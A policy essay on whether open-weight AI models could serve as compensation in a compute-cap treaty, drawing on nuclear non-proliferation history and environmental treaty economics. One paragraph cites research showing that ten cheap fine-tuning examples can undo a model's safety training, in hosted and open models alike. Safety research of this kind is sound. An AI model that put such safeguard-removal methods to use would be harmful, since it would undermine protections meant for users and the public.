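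A country with a nuclear energy programme also has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of the twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules, so a country that broke its promises could lose its fuel. In this account, the assistance restrained recipients because it made them dependent on outsiders and visible to them.

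Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing from the case of Yugoslavia that civilian cooperation may have seriously hampered developing countries' progress toward nuclear weapons capacity. Yugoslavia considered building nuclear weapons, but Miller's data do not list it among the countries that pursued them.

### Cause and selection

Countries did not receive nuclear assistance at random. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training, so it may have wanted the bomb before it received any help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann finds that suppliers mostly gave assistance for strategic reasons, such as strengthening allies or the enemies of their enemies. These countries tend to be in dangerous regions, which alone might make them want nuclear weapons.

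Researchers try to separate these influences statistically by comparing countries that face similar threats, but this works only for threats they can measure. Case studies help because they show the order of events, and Fuhrmann includes India and Pakistan for this purpose.

The same difficulty affects attempts to measure whether the treaty restrains its members. States with no interest in the bomb were the most likely to sign, so few members might pursue weapons even if the treaty changed nothing. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) used statistical methods meant to correct for this and still found that members were less likely to pursue weapons. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises two reasons they give. The treaty reduces uncertainty about what others are doing, which gives states more to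 lose by cheating, and domestic politics helps hold governments to their commitments.

Other researchers doubt that statistics can show whether the treaty limits proliferation. In *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, CSIS counts 13 quantitative studies with differing results and asks whether the effect can be measured. A good comparison needs similar states inside and outside the treaty, but only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and the first three stayed out largely because they wanted nuclear weapons.

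CSIS also notes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea came close to being an exception. It joined the treaty in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. By then, according to IAEA analysis, it had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

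### India's 1974 test

India is the clearest example of a state using civilian nuclear assistance to build a bomb. In 1955 Canada offered India a research reactor under the Colombo Plan, an aid scheme for Asian countries. The United States sold India heavy water for the reactor so that it could run on natural uranium. The reactor, known as CIRUS, started up near Bombay in 1960.

India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but its 1956 agreement with Canada gave nobody a right to inspect, and the IAEA did not yet exist. Reactors of this type are well suited to making plutonium. India built its own plant to extract the plutonium from the used fuel, which broke no inspection rule.

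India fought a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regarded as discriminatory. In 1971, Canada's prime minister warned India that a nuclear explosion using material from Canadian-supplied reactors would force Canada to reassess its cooperation. On 18 May 1974, India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert with plutonium from CIRUS, one of those reactors.

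The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promise, but Canada disagreed. India could argue this because the 1956 agreement did not define "peaceful" and the nuclear powers had spent a decade promoting peaceful explosions. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not have made the same argument, since Article II covers all nuclear explosive devices.

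Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it in 1976. This delayed a Canadian-designed power reactor in Rajasthan by years, but India kept the CIRUS research reactor, ran it until 2010, and learned to build its next reactors itself. American leverage was also limited. After the United States tightened its export law in 1978, it stopped supplying fuel to an Indian power station that American companies had built, and France eventually took over the supply.

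The main exporters responded to the test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1978 the United States would export only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves, and the group adopted the same condition in 1992. Until then, staying outside the treaty had not clearly meant losing access to technology. In 2008 the group exempted India from the condition.

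Fuhrmann treats India as evidence that assistance and insecurity together produce weapons programmes. India had capable scientists and a strong motive, so it might well have built a bomb without Canadian help, but the reactor probably saved it years. The case also shows that a written promise of peaceful use offers little protection without inspection. Many open model licences similarly forbid certain uses without giving anyone a way to check.

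### The fuel bank

The IAEA fuel bank is an attempt to assure states that they can buy reactor fuel, so that fewer of them have a reason to build enrichment plants. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, but a country that can enrich its own fuel can use the same machines to reach the level that bombs need, usually about 90%.

In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million for the IAEA's fuel bank, with the backing of the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments contribute another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, Norway, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates did so. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010. No state voted against it, but six abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. Some developing countries feared that rich states would later use the bank as an excuse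 to deny them enrichment technology, which they regarded as part of their right under Article IV.

To reassure customers, the fuel bank does not require them to give up enrichment. A country can apply if it has lost its normal supply for political reasons and cannot get fuel any other way. It must have a safeguards agreement in force and a clean record with the inspectors, and it must pay the market price. The bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2017 and had received its full stock of 90 tonnes by the end of 2019, enough to run one large reactor for about three years.

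The bank hasn't visibly persuaded any state to abandon enrichment. No country had drawn on it by the mid-2020s, because the commercial market was working. Iran, the state whose enrichment worried donors most, argued that it needed its own capability because foreign suppliers had let it down before, and a three-year reserve controlled by other governments did not resolve that concern.

Individual deals have achieved more. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes American cooperation agreements with the United Arab Emirates, finalised in 2009, and later with Taiwan, that required each partner to give up making its own fuel. Some officials called this the "gold standard". Both partners wanted American technology and depended on American protection, so the agreements do not show what the offer of fuel alone would have achieved.

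### What persuaded states to join?

Some governments expected access to technology in return for joining the treaty. During the negotiations, Mexico and other countries pressed for a stronger duty to help with civilian nuclear technology, and Article IV became more generous as a result. North Korea joined in 1985 after the Soviet Union promised it nuclear power stations, which never arrived. Under a 1994 agreement, a consortium led by the United States began building two reactors there in return for a freeze on North Korea's weapons work, but abandoned them unfinished when the agreement collapsed. The two deals suggest that an offer of technology can persuade a reluctant state to sign, but that the state may not keep its commitments if it still wants nuclear weapons or the supplier doesn't deliver.

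Security interests explain more of the membership. West Germany, Japan and other American allies had US protection and less need for their own bomb. South Korea ratified in 1975, when the United States was pressing it to abandon a weapons effort and not to buy a French reprocessing plant. Miller records that Washington intervened in the 1970s against exports of sensitive technology to South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan. In every case it stopped at least part of the export or secured stronger safeguards.

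Nuclear assistance does not look much like a reward for joining the treaty, either. The main suppliers began signing cooperation agreements more than a decade before the treaty existed, and Fuhrmann's study of suppliers found very little evidence that non-proliferation guided their choices. Argentina and Brazil acquired power reactors while outside the treaty. Argentina joined only in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after they had ended military rule and settled their rivalry.

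About 190 states belong to the treaty, but only about one in six has a working nuclear energy programme. Most of the others have never received the main benefit in Article IV. They had no plans for a bomb, so they gave up little by promising not to build one, and they valued the same promise from their neighbours. Many non-frontier states might accept a compute cap for a similar reason if they believed that superintelligence was dangerous. States with serious ambitions in AI would be harder to persuade, as India and Pakistan were in the nuclear case.

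### How far does the analogy with open models hold?

An open model most resembles the fuel in the IAEA's bank. A government that can download a capable model has less need to train its own, just as a government with a secure fuel supply has less need to enrich uranium. Both also give their owner a head start towards the forbidden product. Making reactor fuel takes roughly two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. A downloaded model gives its owner the benefit of all the compute its developer spent on training, so the draft agreement limits post-training separately.

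Each kilogram of uranium is in only one place, so IAEA inspectors can weigh it, seal it and compare their figures with the operator's records. This doesn't work for model files, because anyone can copy one without leaving a shortage. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes building safeguards into the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running. This might work in large data centres, but Gomes points out that smaller models now run on consumer machines.

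Suppliers can also measure how much nuclear fuel a country uses. A typical power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, and it stops if the supplier refuses the next delivery. Running a model uses electricity and wears out chips, but the model itself lasts indefinitely. A coalition could withhold later versions only from everyone at once, so countries would have little of the incentive Miller describes to behave well to keep their supplies. Chips are more like nuclear fuel, because they are physical and a state that wants newer ones has to keep buying them.

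Physical goods aren't fully recoverable either. Once the CIRUS reactor was running in India, Canada could punish India but could not take the reactor back. Releasing a model openly makes this problem worse, because the supplier also loses most of its ability to punish.

The analogy is more favourable to open models on by-products. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium whether or not the operator wants it, and a state with a reprocessing plant can extract that plutonium for a bomb. Running a model produces text, code or images and leaves its weights unchanged. To get a stronger model, the operator has to do a training run, which needs far more computing power than answering a user's questions. Scher and colleagues base their monitoring on this difference, so inspectors would first establish whether chips are running existing models or training new ones.

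The separation isn't perfect. A model's answers can be used to train another model (distillation). A model that writes good code can also help researchers find better training methods, and Scher and colleagues worry that AI could eventually speed up AI research by automating it. But distillation still requires a training run that is subject to the compute limits, and the draft agreement restricts the relevant research. A state that misused an open model in these ways would have to break other rules, whereas India could extract its plutonium without breaking any.

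Nuclear fuel is safer to share than an open model when the danger lies in the model itself. Reactor fuel cannot explode like a bomb, and turning it into bomb material takes an enrichment plant, whereas removing a model's safeguards takes very little data or money. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten specially written training examples, costing less than $0.20, undermined the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model. The researchers found the same weakness in Llama 2, an open model whose developer could not cut off anyone who exploited it.

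## What do developing states ask for, and would open models supply it?

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never had a use for the reactors that Article IV offered them. Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid repeating this mismatch by first checking what governments have asked for in UN resolutions, summit declarations and regional plans. Developing states ask for open models in these documents, but they give more space to computing power, money, skills training and a part in writing the rules.

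Dennis and colleagues group the reasons people give for sharing AI's benefits under economic growth, technological self-determination and geopolitics. The geopolitical reasons come mostly from the suppliers, who want allies, customers and support for their own rules. Developing states want growth, self-determination and a say in making those rules, and Dennis and colleagues recommend giving them that say.

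### Growth

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries. China proposed it, more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. It encouraged governments to help one another through training, joint research and technology transfer on mutually agreed terms. Suppliers could agree easily because the resolution left the terms to them and, as under Article IV, a country that received nothing would have no way to claim anything.

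Other demands are for specific sums of money. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI reported, in *Governing AI for Humanity*, that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country, and it proposed a global fund to help close the gap. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion for such a fund, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing. That sum could pay for about three thousand training runs at the compute cap. African governments had already proposed a $60 billion fund for the continent at a meeting in Kigali in April 2025. Governments that ask for sums like these mainly want things other than the model itself, such as skills, data and computing.

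At the Delhi summit, 87 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a joint declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026). The participants recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI", and said that open-source applications can help AI spread, but only "where appropriate". They promised no particular model or number of chips, and described the declaration's charter on access to AI as voluntary and non-binding. A firmer text would probably not have won the support of so many governments with opposed interests.

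### Self-determination

Dennis and colleagues define technological self-determination as a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and values, without undue outside control. BRICS, a group of 11 large emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil, has made the plainest demand for it. In a July 2025 statement on AI, its leaders supported the right of all countries to build up AI research and "foster technological autonomy" (quoted in ITWeb Africa). They also backed open-source AI and the worldwide sharing of technology (Cardoso, 2025, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*). Their host, Brazil's President Lula, said that AI "must not be a privilege for the few" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*).

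The BRICS leaders repeated the theme in Delhi in September 2026, calling for a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", according to Rediff's *BRICS Summit Pushes For Safe And Inclusive AI Development* (2026). The group's science academies similarly complained in INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026) that AI capability remains concentrated in a few countries and firms.

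A compute cap conflicts directly with this demand, because a government that claims a right to build up its own AI research would have to accept foreign approval for its larger projects. At the February summit in Delhi, the Indian company Sarvam AI presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion weights that it had trained from scratch. Runs like these are well above 10^22 FLOP, so under the MIRI draft Sarvam would have needed written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. A country without such a company might accept a finished model as fair compensation, but India would be giving up more because it already has companies that can train models.

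### A voice in the rules

*Governing AI for Humanity* found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries, all wealthy, belonged to every one. Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed in Santiago in 2023 to work towards a regional council on AI, partly so that they could speak together.

Many developing states would rather have these discussions at the UN, where each country has one vote. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all members, and scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue's listed topics include gaps in AI capacity and the development of open models. It cannot make binding rules, and its main product is a summary by its two chairs. The United States opposed the panel. In February 2026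 the assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The BRICS declaration of September 2026, reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), asks for more representation of developing countries, especially the poorest, in global decision-making. China's President Xi Jinping similarly told the summit that "International rules must be written by all countries," according to Xinhua's *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (2026). That position would be hard to reconcile with the MIRI draft, which gives the main decisions to the United States and China, because Beijing would have to defend a privilege that it criticises when others have it.

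### China's offer

China already offers open models to developing countries without asking them to limit their training in return. At the UN's AI for Good conference in Geneva in July 2026, Chinese officials contrasted China's open models with American ones that can be restrictive and expensive. Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026) describes a panel where officials from Zambia, the Maldives, Pakistan and Russia spoke alongside the Chinese hosts. The speakers repeatedly argued that a few rich nations should not keep AI's benefits to themselves. China organised the panel, so the speakers represent its partners rather than developing countries in general.

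A week later, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Ten were African and twelve Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), and the others included Russia, Brazil and Cuba. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the signatories.

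Eight more countries had joined WAICO by the time SESEC, a European standards office in China, published *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Its list of 37 members includes seven of the eleven BRICS countries, but not India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates.

WAICO's main priority is capacity building, through training, joint research and wider access to AI services. It is also meant to support the UN's work on AI and to match suppliers of AI with users, including by encouraging members to build open-source projects together. None of this involves a cap on compute. SESEC compares WAICO to China's Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure projects, and leaves open whether members will shape its standards or adopt Chinese ones.

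Xi made the offer more specific at the BRICS summit. On 12 September he invited the other members to take part in WAICO, according to Global Times' *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session I* (2026). The next day he promised that China would lead a BRICS open-source AI community, support cooperation on large language models, and hold seminars and training courses. Xinhua's *Highlights of Xi's remarks on BRICS cooperation* (2026) also mentions a shared cloud platform and an alliance for training engineers. A Hindustan Times editorial describes pooled computing power as part of the plan, but the closest item in Xinhua's account is the cloud platform, and Xinhua gives no number of chips.

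The other members' reaction is hard to judge. The joint declaration leaves out Xi's plan, but the leaders released the declaration on 12 September, the day before he proposed the open-source community. In it, they also committed themselves to carrying out their 2025 statement, which supports open-source AI. ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026) takes the omission as a sign that India and the United Arab Emirates, among others, have not fully embraced the plan. A better sign of reluctance is that India and the Emirates have stayed out of WAICO.

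Beijing's position could also change. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* contrasts Xi's unconditional support for open source with the work of his officials. China's planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and its standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them. China couldn't take back a model that other countries had already downloaded, but it could make the next one less open. A developing country that relied on Chinese releases might then want an agreement that obliged someone to keep publishing open models.

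### India and France

India and France have proposed an alternative, which the Hindustan Times editorial describes as AI that is strategically autonomous from the technology powers and based on democratic values. Countries would work together on open-access infrastructure and privacy-protecting ways to share data. The newspaper prefers this to China's offer because Chinese law requires models to align with state objectives, and because it doubts that a Beijing-led project would be transparent about data.

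The worry about data applies mainly to hosted services. A ministry that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own server doesn't have to send any data to China. The worry about values applies to downloaded models too, because the developer's choices about what the model should say or refuse to discuss come with the weights. A ministry can train some of this out if it notices the problem and has people who can fix it.

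The Franco-Indian proposal deals more directly with the infrastructure that poorer countries lack, although the editorial gives no budget for it. India seems to take this part seriously, as its government has made more than 38,000 AI chips available to Indian researchers and start-ups at a subsidised price of less than a dollar an hour. Many of the countries in WAICO could not afford to do the same.

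### What a downloaded model supplies

Open models help most with self-determination. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan explains that an organisation can run an open model on its own hardware, keep sensitive data there, test the developer's safety claims and improve the model. Kostanyan works for Reflection, a company with an interest in open models, but engineers do not dispute these points. A health ministry could use an open model to summarise patient records that it would not send to a foreign company.

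No one abroad can switch off an open model, which matters most to governments on bad terms with Washington. Dennis and colleagues report that ChatGPT was unavailable in seven UN member states as of January 2025. Llama 3.1, an open model, was widely available worldwide at the time. Five of the seven states without ChatGPT (Belarus, China, Iran, Russia and Venezuela) are now in WAICO.

Users can also adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit that answers expectant mothers' questions by text message, further trained Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on about 320 million tokens of Swahili text. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the further training took about 1.3×10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/700 of the monitored threshold. Companies in Indonesia have adapted open models to Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. Chile's national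 AI centre and its partners built Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, on a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1.

Richer countries also build on open models, which suggests that these models are useful even to states that could pay for alternatives. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Singapore's main national language model is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped fund, is built on DeepSeek-V3.

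These projects show what an open model makes possible, but not how many people in poorer countries use one. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft is a competitor, and its figures don't show how much of this use was through DeepSeek's free app, which runs on the company's own servers. The app gives users a capable model for free, but they depend on a foreign company that could block their accounts. DeepSeek's popularity is therefore better evidence of demand for cheap AI than of demand for local control.

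The contribution of open models to growth is harder to estimate. A free model saves licence fees and lets local firms build products on it. But Dennis and colleagues note that AI has so far raised productivity mainly in work done with software, and less in manual work, which employs most people in poor countries. They also warn that automation could erode these countries' advantage in labour-intensive industries. Open release would not protect them from this, because a bank in London can download the same model as a call centre in Nairobi and may use it to replace the call centre.

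### What a recipient would still need

Reda Sadki of the Geneva Learning Foundation tells health ministries in *You cannot download a data centre* (2026) that they can still gain control over models, but that control over hardware is out of reach for most developing countries. In a 2024 survey of African AI practitioners for the UN Development Programme, only about 5% had access to the computing power they needed. Many places also lack reliable electricity. Sixteen H100 GPUs draw about 16 kilowatts day and night, which is modest for a city office block but difficult for a hospital that already depends on a diesel generator.

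Small models reduce this problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which is below the compute cap, runs in about 16 GB of memory, so a clinic could use it on a good laptop without an internet connection. The cap would encourage smaller models in future, because developers with less compute tend to train them. But small models make more mistakes on hard questions, and a clinic may have nobody who can spot them.

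Data in local languages is often scarcer than computing power. Jacaranda Health's Swahili text was hundreds of times smaller than the amount that would need approval under the MIRI draft. Languages with fewer speakers than Swahili's tens of millions may have much less digital text. The agreement's limits on training would hardly matter for such projects, and money for recording, transcribing and digitising a language would probably help more than another model.

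The shortage also affects the quality of the models on offer. In *IrokoBench* (2025), Adelani and colleagues tested models in 17 African languages and found that they performed much worse than in languages such as English and French. The best open model reached only 63% of the performance of GPT-4o, OpenAI's hosted model at the time. Open models have improved greatly since then, but a government should test a proposed model in its own languages before counting it as compensation.

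Testing a model takes skilled people, as does most of the work of running it. Sadki defines sovereignty in AI as the ability to choose, to leave and to judge. Open models make it easier to choose a supplier and to leave it, but only trained staff can judge whether a model gives sound medical advice in Hausa. A ministry also needs engineers to keep the system running, protect it from intruders and replace the model when a better one appears. This may be why China's offer at the BRICS summit included seminars, courses and an engineers' alliance as well as models. An agreement that offered only models would offer developing countries less than China already does.

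Using an open model, even for years, also gives a government no influence over the size of the next one or what its developer trains it to refuse. The ability to modify the model gives the government some control over refusals, but none over size. States whose main complaint is that others write the rules would receive open models in return for accepting what they object to.

### Hosting a model under the MIRI draft

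Under the MIRI draft, a cluster of up to 16 H100s could stay outside declared facilities. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, or 80 GB each. A computer normally needs to hold a model's weights in this memory to run the model at a useful speed.

Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At 8 bits (one byte) each, they take up about 1,000 GB, which would leave the cluster 280 GB for the data it keeps on each user's conversation. If a conversation of a few thousand words needs half a gigabyte, the cluster could handle about 560 conversations at once. Storing each weight in 4 bits would free another 500 GB but make the model somewhat less accurate. That capacity would be enough for a ministry or a university.

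A national service would need far more. Suppose a country has 20 million people and one in a thousand is using the model at a busy moment. That makes 20,000 simultaneous conversations, which at 8 bits per weight would take 36 such clusters, or nearly 600 H100s. At 2025 prices the chips alone would cost about $18 million.

Kimi K2 could be part of the bargain only as a model from before the agreement, because training it took roughly three times the compute cap. Moonshot trained it on about 15 trillion fragments of text, and the model uses about 32 billion of its weights for each one. A model trained under the cap would be easier to host. Each H100 could hold a full copy of gpt-oss-20B with 64 GB left over, so 16 of them could handle about 2,000 conversations at once on the same assumptions. That might serve a country of two million people, such as Lesotho, without any declared facility. A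 country of 20 million would need about 160 chips, costing some $5 million, and would have to declare them.

Using the compensation widely would therefore bring many recipients under inspection, including some that would otherwise have no large cluster to declare. Inspections could be uncomfortable even for a government with nothing to hide, because inspectors who reran a sample of a public service's work would be rerunning citizens' questions, perhaps about their health, taxes or legal problems. The draft's ban on taking data off the site would help, but foreign inspectors might still see the questions. A government could try to avoid inspection by splitting its chips among many clusters of 16, but that would look very much like an attempt to hide a training programme.

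Adapting a model would be easier. A training run of up to 10^22 FLOP needs no approval. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s could finish one in about two weeks in 16-bit arithmetic, or about one week in the faster 8-bit arithmetic that some developers now use. The run would cost about $10,000, a hundredth as much as a run at the cap. Memory would be the tighter limit, because training needs roughly ten bytes or more for each weight. A cluster of this size could fully retrain a model of about 100 billion weights at most. The engineers could retrain all of gpt-oss-20B, but on Kimi K2 they could only train a small set of added weights, leaving Moonshot's weights unchanged.

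## Why would a state join for models it can download anyway?

A ministry can run gpt-oss-20B on a few chips without signing the agreement. The coalition can't withhold an open model from a state that refuses to join or take it back from a member that cheats. Economists call such a benefit non-excludable. If the coalition offered only open models, a purely self-interested government would take them and not sign.

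### The decision to sign

Four quantities are enough to describe one government's choice, each measured by its value to that government:

- L is the value of the open models that developers release under the agreement.
- C is the cost of the obligations, including inspections and any larger training runs the government gives up.
- S is the value of support that only members receive.
- P is the penalty for staying out, such as losing the right to buy AI chips.

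A government that joins gets L + S − C. A government that stays out still downloads the models but suffers the penalty, so it gets L − P. Joining is better when

L + S − C > L − P

Since L is on both sides, it cancels, which leaves

S + P > C

The government should join if the members-only support and the penalty for staying out together exceed the cost of the obligations. The value of the models makes no difference, because the government can download them either way. The table shows this with invented numbers, keeping C at 3 and S at 1.

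| L | P | Joining | Staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 + 1 − 3 = 8 | 10 | Stay out |
| 10 | 3 | 10 + 1 − 3 = 8 | 10 − 3 = 7 | Join |
| 100 | 0 | 100 + 1 − 3 = 98 | 100 | Stay out |

In the last row the models are ten times as valuable as in the first, but staying out is still better by 2. If the coalition responded to refusals by releasing better models, it would not make joining more attractive.

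Open models don't deter members from cheating either. A member that secretly ignores its obligations avoids C. If inspectors catch it, it loses S and suffers P, but it keeps L. If they catch cheats with probability d, a member does better by complying only when d(S + P) > C. With S = 1, P = 3 and C = 3, inspectors would have to catch more than three in four cheats, which is hard when a cluster of 1,000 chips can fit in an ordinary-looking building.

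### Free riding in environmental treaties

The safety from a compute cap is non-excludable too. If a cap makes a disaster less likely, it protects every country, including those that didn't sign. A state gets nearly all of that protection whether or not it joins, so the only safety it gains by joining is whatever its own signature adds. Economists call it free riding when a state enjoys this kind of shared benefit while leaving others to accept the cap, and they have studied the problem closely in environmental treaties.

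The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that because no third party can force states to keep an agreement, the agreement has to give each party a reason to stay. In both of his models, these agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that cutting emissions costs a country 3 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 0.8. No country would cut alone. If four countries cut together, each gets 4 × 0.8 − 3 = 0.2. None of them wants to leave, because the remaining three would then get less than their costs and would stop cutting. A fifth country already gets 3.2 without cutting and would get only 5 × 0.8 − 3 = 1 by joining. The treaty therefore stays at four members, although each of 190 countries would gain 149 if they all cut.

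Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that paying reluctant countries has, by itself, almost no effect on how much cooperation states can sustain. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries paid poor ones to stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. This made joining attractive to poor countries, but the rich ones then needed a reason to keep paying, because each would rather the others paid. Open models largely avoid this problem because a training run at the cap costs about a million dollars, which leaves governments little to quarrel over. The members-only support S could cost far more.

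Barrett argues that the threat to restrict trade with non-members kept countries in the Montreal Protocol. Trade restrictions usually hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may not believe such a threat. They believed this one mainly because members wanted to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty. The members of an AI agreement might have a similar motive. In a post about its own proposed agreement, MIRI warns that AI firms in states that stay outside could undercut members' firms, which have to pay for compliance. It suggests banning imports of the outsiders' AI services.

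India's accession to the Montreal Protocol fits the formula. India resisted at first because it planned to make more of the chemicals the treaty restricted. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, it signed in 1992, after it had been promised payments for phasing out the chemicals and its potential export market had shrunk because members could not trade with non-members. Both incentives were present when India signed, so it is unclear from this case which mattered more.

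The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no comparable penalty. Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that China and India took part only because the protocol did not require them to reduce their emissions. Canada did have to reduce its emissions, but in 2005 they were 30% above its target and the government had given up on meeting it. Participation is easy to get when C is close to zero, as it would be for many non-frontier states under a compute cap, because they have few chips to declare and no plans for a large training run. Their main cost might be their share of the cost of monitoring other countries, which MIRI expects to deter small states in particular. MIRI proposes that richer members share these costs, which would reduce C.

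The size of P also depends on who has already joined. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to a shared benefit such as a stable climate produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what the others do. Suppose each member's refusal to trade adds 0.05 to an outsider's penalty. With C = 3 and S = 1, joining is worthwhile only once the agreement has more than 40 members, so it could stall below that number even if every state would be content to belong to a larger agreement. An AI agreement might pass this point sooner, because a few countries control nearly all production of advanced chips and could impose most of the penalty alone if they joined first.

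### What states can already download

Dennis and colleagues raise a more general doubt about sharing AI's benefits, since the market may already be doing it. They point out that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times in total, and that the price of using hosted models was falling. Most people don't need to train a system from scratch to benefit from one. On this view, a treaty right to open models would give states something they already have.

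The best models a state can download are still only a few months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by taking the best open model available and finding the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on Epoch's capability index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It is six months if an open model has to score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

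The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch AI notes that open models do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers focus more on raising public test scores, and that companies sometimes don't release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that the gap is almost twice what the public ones show. In cybersecurity, Epoch puts the lag at six to seven months. A reasonable range is therefore four to eight months, which is short compared with the lag for most technologies that poorer countries import.

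Open models have also become more useful for paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for anything economically valuable, despite the attention it received in January 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two models from the summer of 2026, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rise to more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

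Most of the leading open models come from Chinese companies. Moonshot makes Kimi, Z.ai makes GLM, and DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish strong models. Among American companies, OpenAI publishes gpt-oss and Google publishes Gemma. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2×10^24 FLOP to train and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8×10^24, so both are above the cap in the MIRI draft, as DeepSeek-V3 was.

Open models cost money to run even when their weights are free. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that moderate use of a leading hosted model cost about $18 a month, or about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices have fallen since, but a treaty right to the weights would not cover the chips and electricity needed to run the models.

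### Would states accept a capped world?

The condition S + P > C assumes that the cap will exist whatever one government does. Governments also have to decide whether they want a cap at all, for example when they negotiate the text or vote on it at the UN. If they reject it, developers will go on training larger models and publishing some of them. Let G be the value of the open models that a government expects in that uncapped world, and R the value it places on the reduction in risk. It prefers the cap when

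L + S − C + R > G

L no longer cancels, because the government would get different models in the two worlds.

Suppose again that L = 10, S = 1 and C = 3, and that G = 14 because models would be better without a cap. Before counting safety, the capped world is worth 10 + 1 − 3 = 8, so the government accepts if R, the value it places on the reduction in risk, is more than 6. Part of L comes from models released before the agreement, which stay in use under the MIRI draft. If these are worth 8, new releases under the cap add 2. If the agreement prevented new open releases, the capped world would be worth 8 + 1 − 3 = 6 before counting safety, and R would have to exceed 8. The right to release new open models lowers the required R from 8 to 6, which could be enough to persuade a government that takes the danger seriously but is not alarmed by it.

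The right cannot persuade a government that sees no danger. If R is zero, the models and the support alone must make the cap worth accepting. Models trained under a cap are unlikely to be more valuable than those trained without one, so L probably will not exceed G, and S would have to exceed C. The coalition would then be paying the full cost of the government's obligations and probably more. The money might be better spent convincing the government that the risk is real.

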